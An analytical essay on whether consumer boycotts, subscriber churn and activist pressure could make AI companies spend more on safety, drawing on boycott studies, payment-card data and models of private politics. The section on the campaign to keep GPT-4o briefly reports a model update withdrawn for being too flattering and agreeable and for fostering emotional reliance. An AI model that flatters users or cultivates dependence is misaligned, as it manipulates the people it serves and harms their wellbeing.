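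*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models media commentators who can either investigate AI developers or guess whether they are safe. Commentators gain reputation from correct verdicts and lose it from wrong ones. Without effective regulators, safe development is stable in the model if revenue from adoption exceeds the developer's cost of safety and an investigation costs less than the reputation a commentator would expect to lose by guessing. For example, if a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and guesses are wrong half the time, guessing earns 0 on average, which is 1 less than a correct verdict. Commentators would then investigate at a cost of 0.5, but not at a cost of 5. Investigating a frontier AI company's internal conduct is probably among the more expensive investigations.

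Users can also check for safety themselves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this as a repeated game in which users can monitor a developer at a cost and leave if it proves unsafe. In the model, safe and widely used AI emerged when penalties for unsafe products exceeded the extra cost of safety and the cost of checking was low enough for users to do it occasionally.

These models can show which factors matter, but their thresholds depend on invented values, so they don't predict how many real customers would be enough. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only harm to the immediate user. All four models assume that users are better off with the safe product and would choose it if they could identify it.

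### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, some of ChatGPT's most committed users campaigned for GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI considered less safe in one respect than its replacement, GPT-5. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it too flattering and agreeable. On 7 August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements.

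Users protested the removal of GPT-4o under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it as an option for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts made on X over nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users objected to losing the choice, and at least one hinted at switching to Google's Gemini.

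This case is the strongest counterexample to the hope that customer pressure favours safety, because the pressure worked in almost every other respect. Customers noticed the change, complained in public, and won a concession in days. But the quality they noticed was the model's warmth, which they could feel in every conversation. Users find it harder to recognise emotional dependence, partly because it feels like affection for the product. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model designed for emotional attunement can lead its users to resist its retirement.

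Supporters of customer pressure can fairly reply that the posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, so they do not show that most customers wanted a flattering model. Some protesters reasonably complained about losing a work tool without notice, and a sudden withdrawal could itself harm people who had come to depend on the model. The episode also shows that OpenAI listens to paying users, who might one day demand more safety. But it is easier to mobilise people over the loss of something they enjoy every day than over a safeguard they would benefit from but never see.

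OpenAI's concession was also incomplete. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that the campaign had expanded beyond access to GPT-4o to include such changes in the model's behaviour and how OpenAI managed them.

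On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from users who liked it had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to recreate the model before the deadline. The protests resumed, but this time OpenAI removed the model anyway. The campaign had won users about six more months with GPT-4o and a warmer style in the models that replaced it.

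## Why people join a boycott, and how many keep to it

OpenAI has more than 100 million paying subscribers, so its managers will not notice if one of them cancels over safety. The person who cancels still loses a useful product. The second premise, that enough customers act, holds only if a great many people cancel anyway.

Economists see two problems that discourage people from joining a boycott. The small-agent problem is that one customer's purchases are too small to change what a company does. The free-rider problem is that a successful boycott benefits everyone, including people who kept buying, so each customer has a reason to let others do the boycotting.

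Suppose, using invented numbers, that one cancellation has a one in ten million chance of causing a company to make a concession worth $1 billion to the world. The expected benefit is $100, so a user who cared about everyone equally would cancel if doing so cost less than that, while a selfish user would keep the subscription. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected benefit would be only $1, and most altruists would keep their subscriptions too.

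### Motives for joining

John and Klein (2003), in *The Boycott Puzzle*, tried to explain why boycotts happen despite these problems. In their model, people join if their purchases are large enough to affect the company's decision, if they wrongly believe that they are, if they are extremely altruistic, or if they get satisfaction from taking part. The first condition could apply to one of Anthropic's five largest customers, but it is unlikely to apply to an individual subscriber. A campaign aimed at subscribers therefore has to rely on the other three.

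In *Why We Boycott* (2004), Klein, Smith and John measured people's motives during a real boycott. A European food company, which they give the pseudonym Bremmer, had announced two factory closures although it was profitable, and employees and campaign groups called for a boycott. In the third and tenth weeks of the boycott, interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 1,216 adults. Although 81 per cent disapproved of the closures, only 16 per cent said they were boycotting, and another 17 per cent were tempted to.

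People were more likely to join if they thought the closures especially wrong, believed that boycotts work, or believed that taking part would make them feel better about themselves. They were less likely to join if they accepted arguments against the boycott, such as that it would endanger other jobs or that their own purchases were too small to matter. Frequent buyers of the company's products, who had more to give up, were also less likely to join. The belief that boycotts work and the arguments against joining had the strongest direct effects. But the survey cannot show whether people boycotted because they thought it would work, or came to think so because they were boycotting.

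Respondents also overestimated how many others had joined. The average guess was 27 per cent, and boycotters guessed 40 per cent. People who guessed higher were more likely to take part, which gives organisers a reason to publicise large numbers. Sales fell by less than the survey might suggest. The main affected brand's market share fell to 11 per cent below its previous level in the two weeks after the announcement, then averaged about 4 per cent below that level for four months. After five months it had almost recovered.

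Some people say they would boycott even if it achieved nothing. *Private Sanctions* (Hart, Thesmar and Zingales, 2022) surveyed a representative sample of Americans after Russia invaded Ukraine. Two thirds said they would boycott a company that stayed in Russia, and 43 per cent said they would do so even if it cost them $500. Willingness remained high among people told that they would have no impact. But nobody had to pay the $500, and in the Bremmer boycott far more people disapproved than took part.

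### How far shoppers follow through

*Do Consumers Vote with Their Feet in Response to Negative ESG News?* (Dube, Lee and Wang, 2026), the largest recent study of shoppers, found that store visits did not change significantly, on average, after the media reported environmental, social or governance failings at retailers. It used records of store visits and card payments for more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave with more social consciousness* (2026).

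Shoppers visited less in counties where people cared more about such issues and visited more in counties where people cared least, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out. Even in the more concerned markets, spending was only about 3 per cent lower than in the others, and the drop in visits disappeared within six weeks. The University of Iowa reports that Wang advises companies to wait for a protest to pass.

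That advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The study looked at responses to news reports rather than to boycott calls, so it mainly shows what shoppers do when nobody has organised them. The average shopper reacted negatively when national or global media covered the story. *Do Consumers Care About ESG* (2026), which uses barcode-level sales data, also reports that negative environmental and social news significantly reduced demand.

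Conway and Boxell (2026), in *Consuming Values*, found larger and longer-lasting reactions among people with strong views. They studied 116 cases of a company taking a controversial stance, using data from a payment card company that covers about a fifth of American consumption. They inferred cardholders' views from their donations to political and charitable organisations. In the month after a widely known stance, the donors most opposed to it spent 12 per cent less at the company, while those most in favour spent 19 per cent more. Both effects were smaller but still present a year later. On average, taking a stance raised a company's revenue.

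Goya Foods is an extreme case of supporters outspending opponents. Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, used household purchase data to measure the net effect of the 2020 boycott and the buycott by Trump's supporters. Posts and news stories about the boycott outnumbered those about the buycott, yet sales rose by 22 per cent overall and by 56.4 per cent in heavily Republican counties. The researchers found no strong boycott in heavily Democratic counties or among Latino shoppers, who were Goya's core customers. The overall gain disappeared within three weeks.

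Goya's sales rose during the boycott, although social media gave the impression that they would fall. An AI safety campaign may be less likely to provoke a buycott if it demands more testing, which few customers oppose. If it attacks a company's politics or military contracts, people who approve of them may subscribe in response.

### Why Bud Light was different

In April 2023 the beer brand Bud Light worked with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, on a social media promotion, and prominent conservatives called for a boycott. Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2024), in *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later*, tracked a panel of 150,000 households. Sales were about 28 per cent below their usual level in the first three months and 32 per cent below in the last quarter of the year.

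Even so, most regular buyers kept buying some Bud Light. *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026) summarises a study by Aljoscha Janssen of Singapore Management University, who followed 585 households that had bought at least 18 litres of the beer in each of the two previous years. On average, they cut their purchases by 34 to 37 per cent and replaced about half of that volume with other beer.

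The losses lasted. Fortune (2024) reported that Bud Light's share of beer sales in American stores fell from more than 10 per cent in February 2023 to 6.5 per cent in July 2024. Everything PR's *Has Bud Light Recovered?* (2026) cites an estimate that the brand will sell 12.7 million barrels in the United States in 2026, 19.6 per cent fewer than in 2024. Americans are drinking less beer overall, which may explain part of the fall in barrels sold but not the earlier loss of market share.

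The Bud Light boycott was easier to join and sustain partly because rival light beers cost and taste much the same. Most of the loyal customers who left went to Coors or Miller. Some Goya products were harder to replace. Liaukonyte explained in MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023) that the Goya boycott affected beans more than adobo seasoning, which has fewer close substitutes.

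Bud Light also had few defenders. Experts told ABC News that some LGBTQ advocates saw the company's first response as an attempt to placate the boycotters, which angered people on the left as well. People often drink beer with friends, who can see the label, and Liaukonyte and colleagues found that social drinkers were more likely to stop buying Bud Light than people who mostly drank in private. Shops and bars then gave the brand less shelf space and fewer taps, so even customers who did not object to it saw it less often. This probably explains why sales in Democratic counties kept falling.

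These explanations come from a single case that researchers chose because it was unusual, so nobody can say how much each factor mattered. Chatbots, like light beers, have close substitutes. But people mostly use chatbots in private, and an app store does not run out of shelf space, so a chatbot boycott would lack two of the things that may have helped this one last.

Boycotters also tend to drop out as their anger fades. *Vanishing Boycott Impetus* (Lasarov, Hoffmann and Orth, 2021) examines this in four settings, including video streaming and ride-sharing. It describes a "heat-up" phase, when emotion and the wish to feel good about themselves lead people to join, and a "cool-down" phase, when they think harder about what they give up by boycotting and whether the boycott is working.

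Subscriptions may slow this loss. A beer drinker has to decide again on every shopping trip whether to keep boycotting, while a former ChatGPT subscriber withholds payment by doing nothing. Free users have no such help, because they can return to the website at any time.

### What giving up a chatbot costs its user

In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a payment. Each person accepted or refused one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount to estimate how much people would need to be paid.

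| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users surveyed | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean payment needed | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment needed | about $3.40 | about $11.40 |

In the 2026 survey, half of users would go without AI for a month for roughly the price of lunch. A minority would want very large sums, which is why the mean is about eleven times the median. About 12 per cent refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they add about $60 to the mean, or nearly half of it.

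A boycott could therefore recruit many people who would give up little by joining, but they may not be the people whose departure would hurt a company. People who used AI more often needed a larger payment, and frequency of use was the strongest predictor of the amount. People who used AI for work or had a paid subscription also needed more. So the easiest people to recruit are mostly occasional users, many of whom pay nothing.

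These figures probably overstate how much a person would lose by boycotting one company. The question covered every AI tool, whereas someone who boycotts ChatGPT can still use Claude or Gemini. Respondents already used 2.6 products on average. A person who finds a rival almost as good would lose only a little quality and have the trouble of moving saved conversations and settings. But the offers were hypothetical, and people may have misjudged how much they would miss the tools.

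For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop for $40 a week. The researchers blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely and saw more people in person, and the time they spent working did not change significantly.

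They may still have lost something, because people can work the same hours and get less done. Anyone who could not give up AI for $40 a week had also stayed out of the study. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group still reported using AI less than the one-day group. But among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference was not significant. Boycott pledge counts need the same caution, because they also rely on what people say about their own behaviour.

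### The argument over cancelling

In May 2024, after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, people worried about AI risk argued over whether to keep paying for ChatGPT. Some who favoured cancelling reasoned that spending $20 a month on it was wrong if there was even a tiny chance that the money would contribute to a catastrophe. Some also wanted people to avoid the free version, because their conversations might be valuable to OpenAI as data. Others thought it wrong to fund a company they considered reckless, much as a vegetarian refuses meat without calculating the effect on farms.

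Opponents replied that $20 would make almost no difference to OpenAI, while ChatGPT made them and their colleagues much more productive. If some of that work reduces AI risk, cancelling could do more harm than good. Suppose ChatGPT saves a safety researcher two hours a month, worth $50 an hour. Cancelling would lose $100 of work to withhold $20. This is a strong argument against giving up AI altogether but a weak one against switching, because if a rival provided 95 per cent of the benefit, the loss would be only $5.

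Some opponents proposed donating to safety work instead of cancelling. AI safety receives far less money than the development of more capable models, so $240 a year could matter more there than it does to OpenAI. Supporters of cancelling doubted this, because large donors already fund the most promising projects and the field may need skilled people more than money. People who cancel and switch to a free product can do both by donating the $240 a year they save, although those who switch to a paid rival do not have that saving.

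Supporters also argued that a subscription is worth more to OpenAI than the fee, because investors look at subscriber numbers to judge whether the company can earn back its computing costs. The effect of losing free users is less clear, because OpenAI spends money to serve each one.

The best argument that a single cancellation matters is that a person who announces it may persuade others, who may persuade others in turn. If each cancellation led to an average of 0.5 more, the first would eventually produce a total of two, including itself. With an average of 0.9, the total would be ten. Ten cancellations are still negligible among 100 million subscribers, so persuading friends one at a time is not enough unless journalists or OpenAI's own staff take notice.

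## What lost customers cost an AI company

A campaign that persuades many people to cancel still fails if the lost revenue barely matters to the company. The best evidence on how paying customers behave comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published in October by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

### What card payments show

*Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) uses anonymised card records from Fiserv, a payments company, covering 174 million American consumers and 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. It identifies payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI from the transaction descriptions. Someone who buys groceries with one card and ChatGPT with another could look like a person who doesn't pay for AI, so the main analysis counts people only in months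 when they made at least 20 transactions. This rule cut the sample to 82 million people.

In April 2026, 2.9 per cent of consumers paid at least one of the four companies, with 2.4 per cent paying OpenAI and 0.5 per cent paying Anthropic. Nearly all of those who paid had plans costing $30 a month or less. New England Public Media (2026) reports a similar share from Bank of America's customer records, with about 3 per cent of households paying for AI in February.

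The 2.9 per cent amounts to roughly 6 million people, according to *Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026). On the same basis, about 5 million Americans were paying for ChatGPT, a tenth of the 50 million individual subscribers OpenAI counted worldwide in February. The others live in other countries or paid in ways the study may have missed, such as through Apple's or Google's app store.

Most new subscribers to AI services leave within a year. Kitson (2026), in *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%*, gives the share still paying after each period. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), adds the one-year figure for xAI.

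| Company | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% | 65% | 55% | about 45% |
| Anthropic | about 65% | about 50% | about 40% | about 30% |
| xAI | about 65% | about 50% | about 40% | about 33% |

Of the four companies, Google kept the smallest share of its subscribers for a year: just over 20 per cent according to Kitson, or 25 per cent according to 凤凰网. Kitson's figure fits better with the range of 20 to 45 per cent that Egan and colleagues give for the four. In the same data, Netflix and Spotify kept about 70 per cent of their subscribers for a year, according to Faisal.

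Customers also move when a better model appears. In the month that OpenAI or Anthropic releases one, the share of the rival's customers who start paying the releasing company rises by about 25 per cent, according to Kitson. This figure is the relative increase in the switching rate, not the share of customers who leave.

To estimate how customers respond to price, the researchers fitted a model of demand to the payments. They found that people differ a lot in how much they value AI, but much less in which company's product they prefer. 凤凰网 reports a price elasticity (the percentage change in demand for a one per cent change in price) of about -4.6, so a company that raised its price by 10 per cent would lose about 46 per cent of its demand.

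The records don't cover free users or accounts that employers pay for, and they can't show why anyone left. They also end before OpenAI released GPT-6.

### Easy to leave, hard to notice

These results are somewhat encouraging for boycott organisers, because a subscriber who cancels ChatGPT can find a close substitute at a similar price, and many subscribers already change companies for ordinary reasons.

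Switching between AI assistants may not stay easy. In 2026, Google began connecting Gemini to its users' email, photographs and search history (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). A user whose assistant has learned from years of email will lose more by switching. Even now, customers don't always switch when it is easy. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, and found that demand for particular models persisted although changing seemed easy.

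Many people cancel even without a boycott, which is discouraging for organisers. Churn is the share of paying customers who leave in a given period, for any reason. Of every 55 new OpenAI subscribers who remained after six months, about 10 had left six months later, a monthly churn of 3.3 per cent. If 80 million of OpenAI's 100 million paying subscribers are individuals, and this rate applies to all of them, 2.6 million cancel in an ordinary month. The real number may well be higher, because newer subscribers leave faster.

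If 1.5 million boycotters cancelled evenly over a year, monthly cancellations would rise by 125,000, or less than 5 per cent. OpenAI's managers could easily attribute that to chance or to a rival's new model. If all 1.5 million cancelled in one month, cancellations would rise by more than half, and managers would certainly notice. Organisers therefore have good reason to choose a single week for cancelling and to ask people to tell the company why they are leaving.

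Even then, outsiders might not notice the loss. OpenAI gained an average of more than 4 million paying users a month, including those at businesses, between February and early December, so losing 1.5 million would have cancelled out less than two weeks of growth.

Even a large change in customer numbers can be hard to explain. The number of paying Anthropic customers tripled between January and April 2026. Kitson attributes this to the release of Claude 4.6 in February, but the campaign to cancel ChatGPT was under way in the same months. Each new customer may have joined because of the boycott, the better model, or both.

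Because customers readily switch to the best model, safety testing also costs a company more when it delays a release. If a company holds back a finished model for three months of extra testing while a rival releases one, some of its subscribers will leave for the rival. They will penalize the company for its caution without intending to, and they will probably outnumber the customers most boycotts could draw away.

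AI companies may take fewer free users than paying users from one another. A study summarised by the Robert H. Smith School of Business used worldwide app-store data on seven assistants up to December 2025. It found that the whole market grew around the time of big launches, and found little sign that the leading products took users from each other. People can keep several free apps on a phone, but Egan and colleagues found that paying for more than one service had become less common.

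### What 1.5 million cancellations would cost

Suppose that 1.5 million people cancel a $20 monthly plan and stay away for a year. The company loses

1.5 million × $20 × 12 = $360 million.

That is 1.2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $30 billion a year. OpenAI was earning slightly less than that in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $6.7 billion. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), and by the end of September it was earning at a rate of about $50 billion a year. The rate was the same at the end of November (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). At that rate, the loss is 0.7 per cent of revenue.

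Even this overstates the damage, because some boycotters would have cancelled during the year anyway. If they would have cancelled as quickly as OpenAI's new subscribers do, they would have paid for about 7.4 more months on average, and the loss falls to about $220 million. If they had already been subscribers for six months or more, the loss is about $300 million. The company also saves the cost of answering their questions.

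Other effects could make the loss larger. Some boycotters pay for more expensive plans, and some persuade friends to leave. The most important effect may be on people who haven't subscribed yet, because a company that loses more than half of its new subscribers within a year has to keep replacing them. If it normally signs up 50 million people a year and a bad reputation puts off 3 per cent of them, it loses another 1.5 million subscribers, who won't appear in a count of cancellations.

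OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter, which leaves out some costs, was $10.9 billion. Losing $360 million a year, or $90 million a quarter, to the boycott would have increased that loss by less than 1 per cent. Managers might take the boycott more seriously now that growth has paused. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. But a company that far behind has larger problems than a boycott, and it may have less money to spend on safety. Whether managers would give in to avoid losing $360 million also depends on how much the safety work would cost.

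### Distrust as a price rise

The elasticity offers another way to estimate the loss, without guessing how many people will join a boycott. Suppose that 5 per cent of subscribers feel uneasy about paying a company they consider careless, and that each would pay $2 a month to be rid of the feeling. For them, a $20 plan in effect costs $22, a rise of 10 per cent. With an elasticity of -4.6, 46 per cent of them leave:

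5 per cent × 46 per cent = 2.3 per cent of all subscribers.

If OpenAI has 80 million individual subscribers, losing about 1.8 million of them would cost it about $440 million a year. Mild distrust among a small minority could therefore cost as much as a large organised boycott.

The estimate assumes that subscribers respond to $2 of unease as they would to a $2 price increase, although the unease may fade while the higher price remains. It also assumes that distrustful subscribers are as sensitive to price as everyone else. But people who follow AI closely enough to distrust a company may also be its heaviest users, who would find it harder to leave.

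This calculation is approximate because an elasticity describes small changes in price. If demand instead falls by the same proportion with each successive small increase, a 10 per cent rise drives away about 35 per cent of these customers, and the total loss is 1.8 per cent of subscribers instead of 2.3. Either way, part of the loss would be people who never sign up, so cancellations alone would be lower.

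The estimate also holds only if people trust a rival more. Because preferences for particular companies are weak, someone who distrusts only OpenAI can easily switch, but someone who distrusts every AI company equally must either pay one of them or give up AI. Campaigners who call the whole industry reckless may therefore persuade fewer subscribers to leave each company than campaigners who single one out.

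Customers who respond this strongly to price are also easy to win back. By the same logic, a $2 discount would cancel out $2 of unease. If OpenAI could offer it only to the 4 million distrustful subscribers, it would give up $96 million a year instead of losing $440 million. It can't identify them exactly, but it could offer the discount to anyone who starts to cancel. Some people would find the offer insulting because they object to what the company does. Others would take it, and the company would have spent money on discounts instead of safety. OpenAI has already used lower prices to compete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits "aggressive price cuts" with part of its recovery.

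### Free users

A free user who leaves may save the company money. OpenAI's $1 billion a year from advertising comes to about 90 cents for each of its roughly 1.1 billion free users, or 8 cents a month. If a free user asks 100 questions a month and each costs a tenth of a cent to answer, serving that user costs 10 cents a month, so OpenAI gains 2 cents a month if the user leaves. The cost per question is a guess, but advertising revenue per user is so low that losing even a million free users would barely affect profit.

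Free users are worth more to an AI company as potential subscribers than as viewers of adverts. If a free user has a 2 per cent chance of taking out a $20-a-month subscription within a year, and new subscribers pay for an average of 7.4 months in their first year, that chance is worth about $3, more than the company would earn from showing the user adverts for three years. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) analyses this trade-off in a theoretical model. When competition increases, users leave more readily, which reduces what the company can earn from adverts. It then has more reason to give free users answers without adverts, in the hope that they will subscribe. A company facing a boycott by free users might also respond by removing adverts, which would please those users but not improve safety.

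Companies can also train models on free users' conversations. Egan and colleagues point out that AI companies generally don't train on business customers' data, which makes consumers a more valuable source of training data. But one person's conversations are worth very little to a company with a billion users. Departures would do more harm if they reduced the growth in weekly users that OpenAI reports to investors and advertisers. That would take many millions of people, because ChatGPT gained about 300 million weekly users between February and December.

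### Revenue from businesses

Consumers' share of OpenAI's revenue is shrinking. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 75 per cent of revenue in 2024 and 60 per cent at the beginning of 2026, according to estimates that Egan and colleagues cite. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that business customers accounted for more than half by the third quarter. *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (GameBusiness.jp, 2026) reports that OpenAI's business revenue doubled in a quarter, which is consistent with Blake's account. If businesses had provided 40 per cent of the second quarter's $6.7 billion, doubling that would give about $5.4 billion, or 54 per cent of the third quarter's $10 billion.

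The same boycott therefore does less damage each year. A boycott that cut consumer revenue by 2 per cent would have cost OpenAI 1.5 per cent of its total revenue in 2024, 1.2 per cent at the start of 2026 and less than 1 per cent by the autumn. Anthropic, which gets about a fifth of its revenue from consumers, would lose 0.4 per cent.

Large business customers can apply far more pressure than consumers. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue and pay an average of roughly $2.2 billion a year each. That equals the payments of about 9 million people subscribing at $20 a month. An organiser who persuaded one of these five to leave would cost Anthropic more revenue than the largest consumer boycott considered here.

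Many businesses could carry out such a threat without giving up AI. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed business leaders, found that companies buy from several AI providers at once. A company with two suppliers can shift work from one to the other, starting with a small share as a warning.

But businesses often have less reason than consumers to use this power for safety. A purchasing manager is responsible for cost, reliability and the security of the company's own data, and will probably press for safety where a failure would harm the company or its customers. If a model helped a stranger build a weapon, the harm would fall mostly on others, as it would if the customer were an individual subscriber. Changing suppliers also means checking a new product's security and retraining staff. Makers of conventional business software kept a median of 91 per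 cent of their revenue from existing customers in 2025, according to a survey that Lisa cites, which suggests that businesses don't often leave a product they have chosen.

### Money from investors

Investors can cover losses that would otherwise force a company to respond to its customers. OpenAI recently completed the first $11 billion of a funding round that values it at $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times. That $11 billion could replace $360 million of lost subscriptions every year for 30 years.

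But OpenAI needs the money for other things. The same $11 billion would cover about a quarter of its operating losses, so the company will have to keep persuading investors that it has a future. A valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times its annual revenue. If investors thought $360 million of annual revenue was permanently lost, and kept the same multiple, they would value OpenAI at $9 billion less. They would lower the valuation by much less if they expected the boycott to fade, and by more if they took it as a sign of further trouble.

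A campaign has more influence when a company needs money from investors. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI is still raising money and plans to sell shares to the public in the first half of 2027, so bad news about subscribers would be especially unwelcome in the months before the sale. Anthropic depends less on new money to cover losses. Dina reports that its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion, and that it made a profit on the adjusted measure.

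Investors who worry about lost subscribers may prefer a price cut or an earlier release of the next model over more safety spending, since either could bring subscribers back faster than safety work that customers cannot see.

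## When companies give in

A company that is losing customers to a boycott can still wait for it to end. Managers who care only about profit will concede if they expect that

lost profit + reputational loss > cost of the demand + cost of further demands.

Lost profit is the profit on sales that the company would lose by refusing and keep by conceding. It is smaller than lost sales, because serving customers costs money. It also excludes sales to people who have settled on a rival and wouldn't return even if the company conceded. If other customers would leave in protest at the concession, managers have to subtract the profit on sales to them.

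Reputational loss covers the other costs of bad publicity, such as researchers who turn down jobs and investors who ask for better terms.

The cost of the demand is what the company gives up by doing what its critics ask. The purchase price of computing power may understate this cost. A company that moves processors from product research to safety research loses whatever the product research would have earned, which it presumably expected to be more than the price of the processors.

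The cost of further demands arises because a company that gives in shows other campaigners that pressure works. They may then ask for more.

### A demand for $1.8 billion

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power for research and gives 2 per cent of it to safety. Campaigners demand 20 per cent, which would cost another $1.8 billion a year. If 1.5 million subscribers joined their boycott, the company would lose $360 million in annual sales. Even if all of that were profit, the company would refuse unless it also expected to lose more than $1.44 billion a year through damage to its reputation, four times the lost sales.

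A smaller demand changes the answer. The last column of this table assumes that giving in would invite further demands costing $200 million.

| Safety share demanded | Extra cost per year | Reputational loss needed | Reputational loss needed if further demands follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $300 million | none | $140 million |
| 10% | $800 million | $440 million | $640 million |
| 20% | $1.8 billion | $1.44 billion | $1.64 billion |

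The $360 million in lost sales alone could be enough to make the company meet the 5 per cent demand. But if serving those subscribers would have cost half of that, the company loses only $180 million in profit, and even the 5 per cent demand would work only if the company also faced $120 million of reputational loss.

The table compares one year of boycott with one year of extra safety work, which makes the boycott look more powerful than it is. If the boycott fades after a year but the company keeps its safety share at 20 per cent for five years, it spends $9 billion to avoid one year's losses. Managers who intend to keep the promise therefore need a much stronger reason to make it than managers who plan to drop it quietly.

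### Private politics

Greenpeace pressed Coca-Cola to stop using HFCs, a group of gases that warm the climate, in its refrigeration equipment. Coca-Cola promised to eliminate them by the 2004 Athens Olympics. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2003), the company acted because it was worried about international media attention, not because of costs or competitors.

The economist David Baron uses the term "private politics" for campaigns that press a company directly instead of asking a government to regulate it. *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) attributes campaigners' influence to the possibility that the public will support them. It also distinguishes three reasons a company might do what campaigners want: profit, altruism and threats. A rise in safety spending after a boycott could come from any of them, so the timing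 alone doesn't prove that the boycott worked.

Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, a working paper that a journal published in 2007, turned the idea into a model. An activist group makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer with three parts: a demand, a reward if the company accepts, and harm if it refuses. A company that cares only about profit accepts if

reward + harm ≥ profit given up by meeting the demand.

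The reward might be public praise, a seal of approval or a promise to leave the company alone. It is added to the left side of the earlier inequality, so a reward worth $100 million would reduce the reputational loss needed by $100 million.

Some companies refuse on principle, and the activists can't be sure which kind they face. They pay for the harm only if the company refuses, and for the reward only if it accepts. Threats are therefore cheap to make against a company that will probably give in. In the paper's worked example, the best ratio of reward to harm is

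(1 − p) × β ÷ (p × α),

where p is the probability that the company responds to pressure, α measures how expensive rewards are to provide, and β measures how expensive harm is to inflict. If the two are equally expensive and p is 80 per cent, the activists should offer a reward a quarter as large as the harm they threaten. This may be why campaigners so rarely hold demonstrations in favour of a company.

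A threat also has to be credible. Activist groups have an advantage because they run many campaigns and can build a reputation for carrying out their threats, while most companies face a campaign only occasionally. The Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group that features in many of the paper's examples, expected each campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year. It kept up pressure on two Mitsubishi companies for eight years, although it had little chance of success from early on. A few thousand angry subscribers who met online would struggle to make a threat as credible.

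RAN does not call its campaigns boycotts. It decided that proving to a company that sales had suffered was too hard, so it targets the company's reputation instead, sometimes with up to a hundred demonstrations in a day.

The activists' promise to stop must also be credible. In the worked example, a company can head off a campaign by volunteering a fraction p/2 of the change that the activists would have demanded. If p is 60 per cent and they would have asked for 18 more percentage points of computing power, the company can satisfy them with 5.4 points, going from 2 per cent to 7.4 per cent. It will do so if that costs less than the harm it avoids. But if the activists cannot bind themselves to stop, they will treat 7.4 per cent as the new starting point and ask for another 18 points, for a total of 25.4 per cent, and a company that expects this will volunteer nothing.

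Baron and Diermeier add that even if one group keeps its word, another may start its own campaign. This seriously complicates bargaining with an AI company, whose critics include people worried about extinction, military contracts, lost jobs and the withdrawal of a favourite model. Nobody can promise that a larger safety budget will satisfy all of them.

### Whom to press

RAN chose Ford when it wanted an American carmaker to act on climate change, even though General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. According to Baron and Diermeier, this was partly because Ford sold most of its cars under one famous name, while General Motors spread its sales over nine. Ford's chairman was also known for supporting environmental causes, and the company had promised to improve the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25 per cent and then backed out. Other groups were already pressing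 Ford, which added to the potential damage.

By the same reasoning, a safety campaign might do better against Anthropic, whose stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly, than against xAI, which has hardly any safety staff. But if promising safety makes a company an easier target, its competitors have a reason to promise less.

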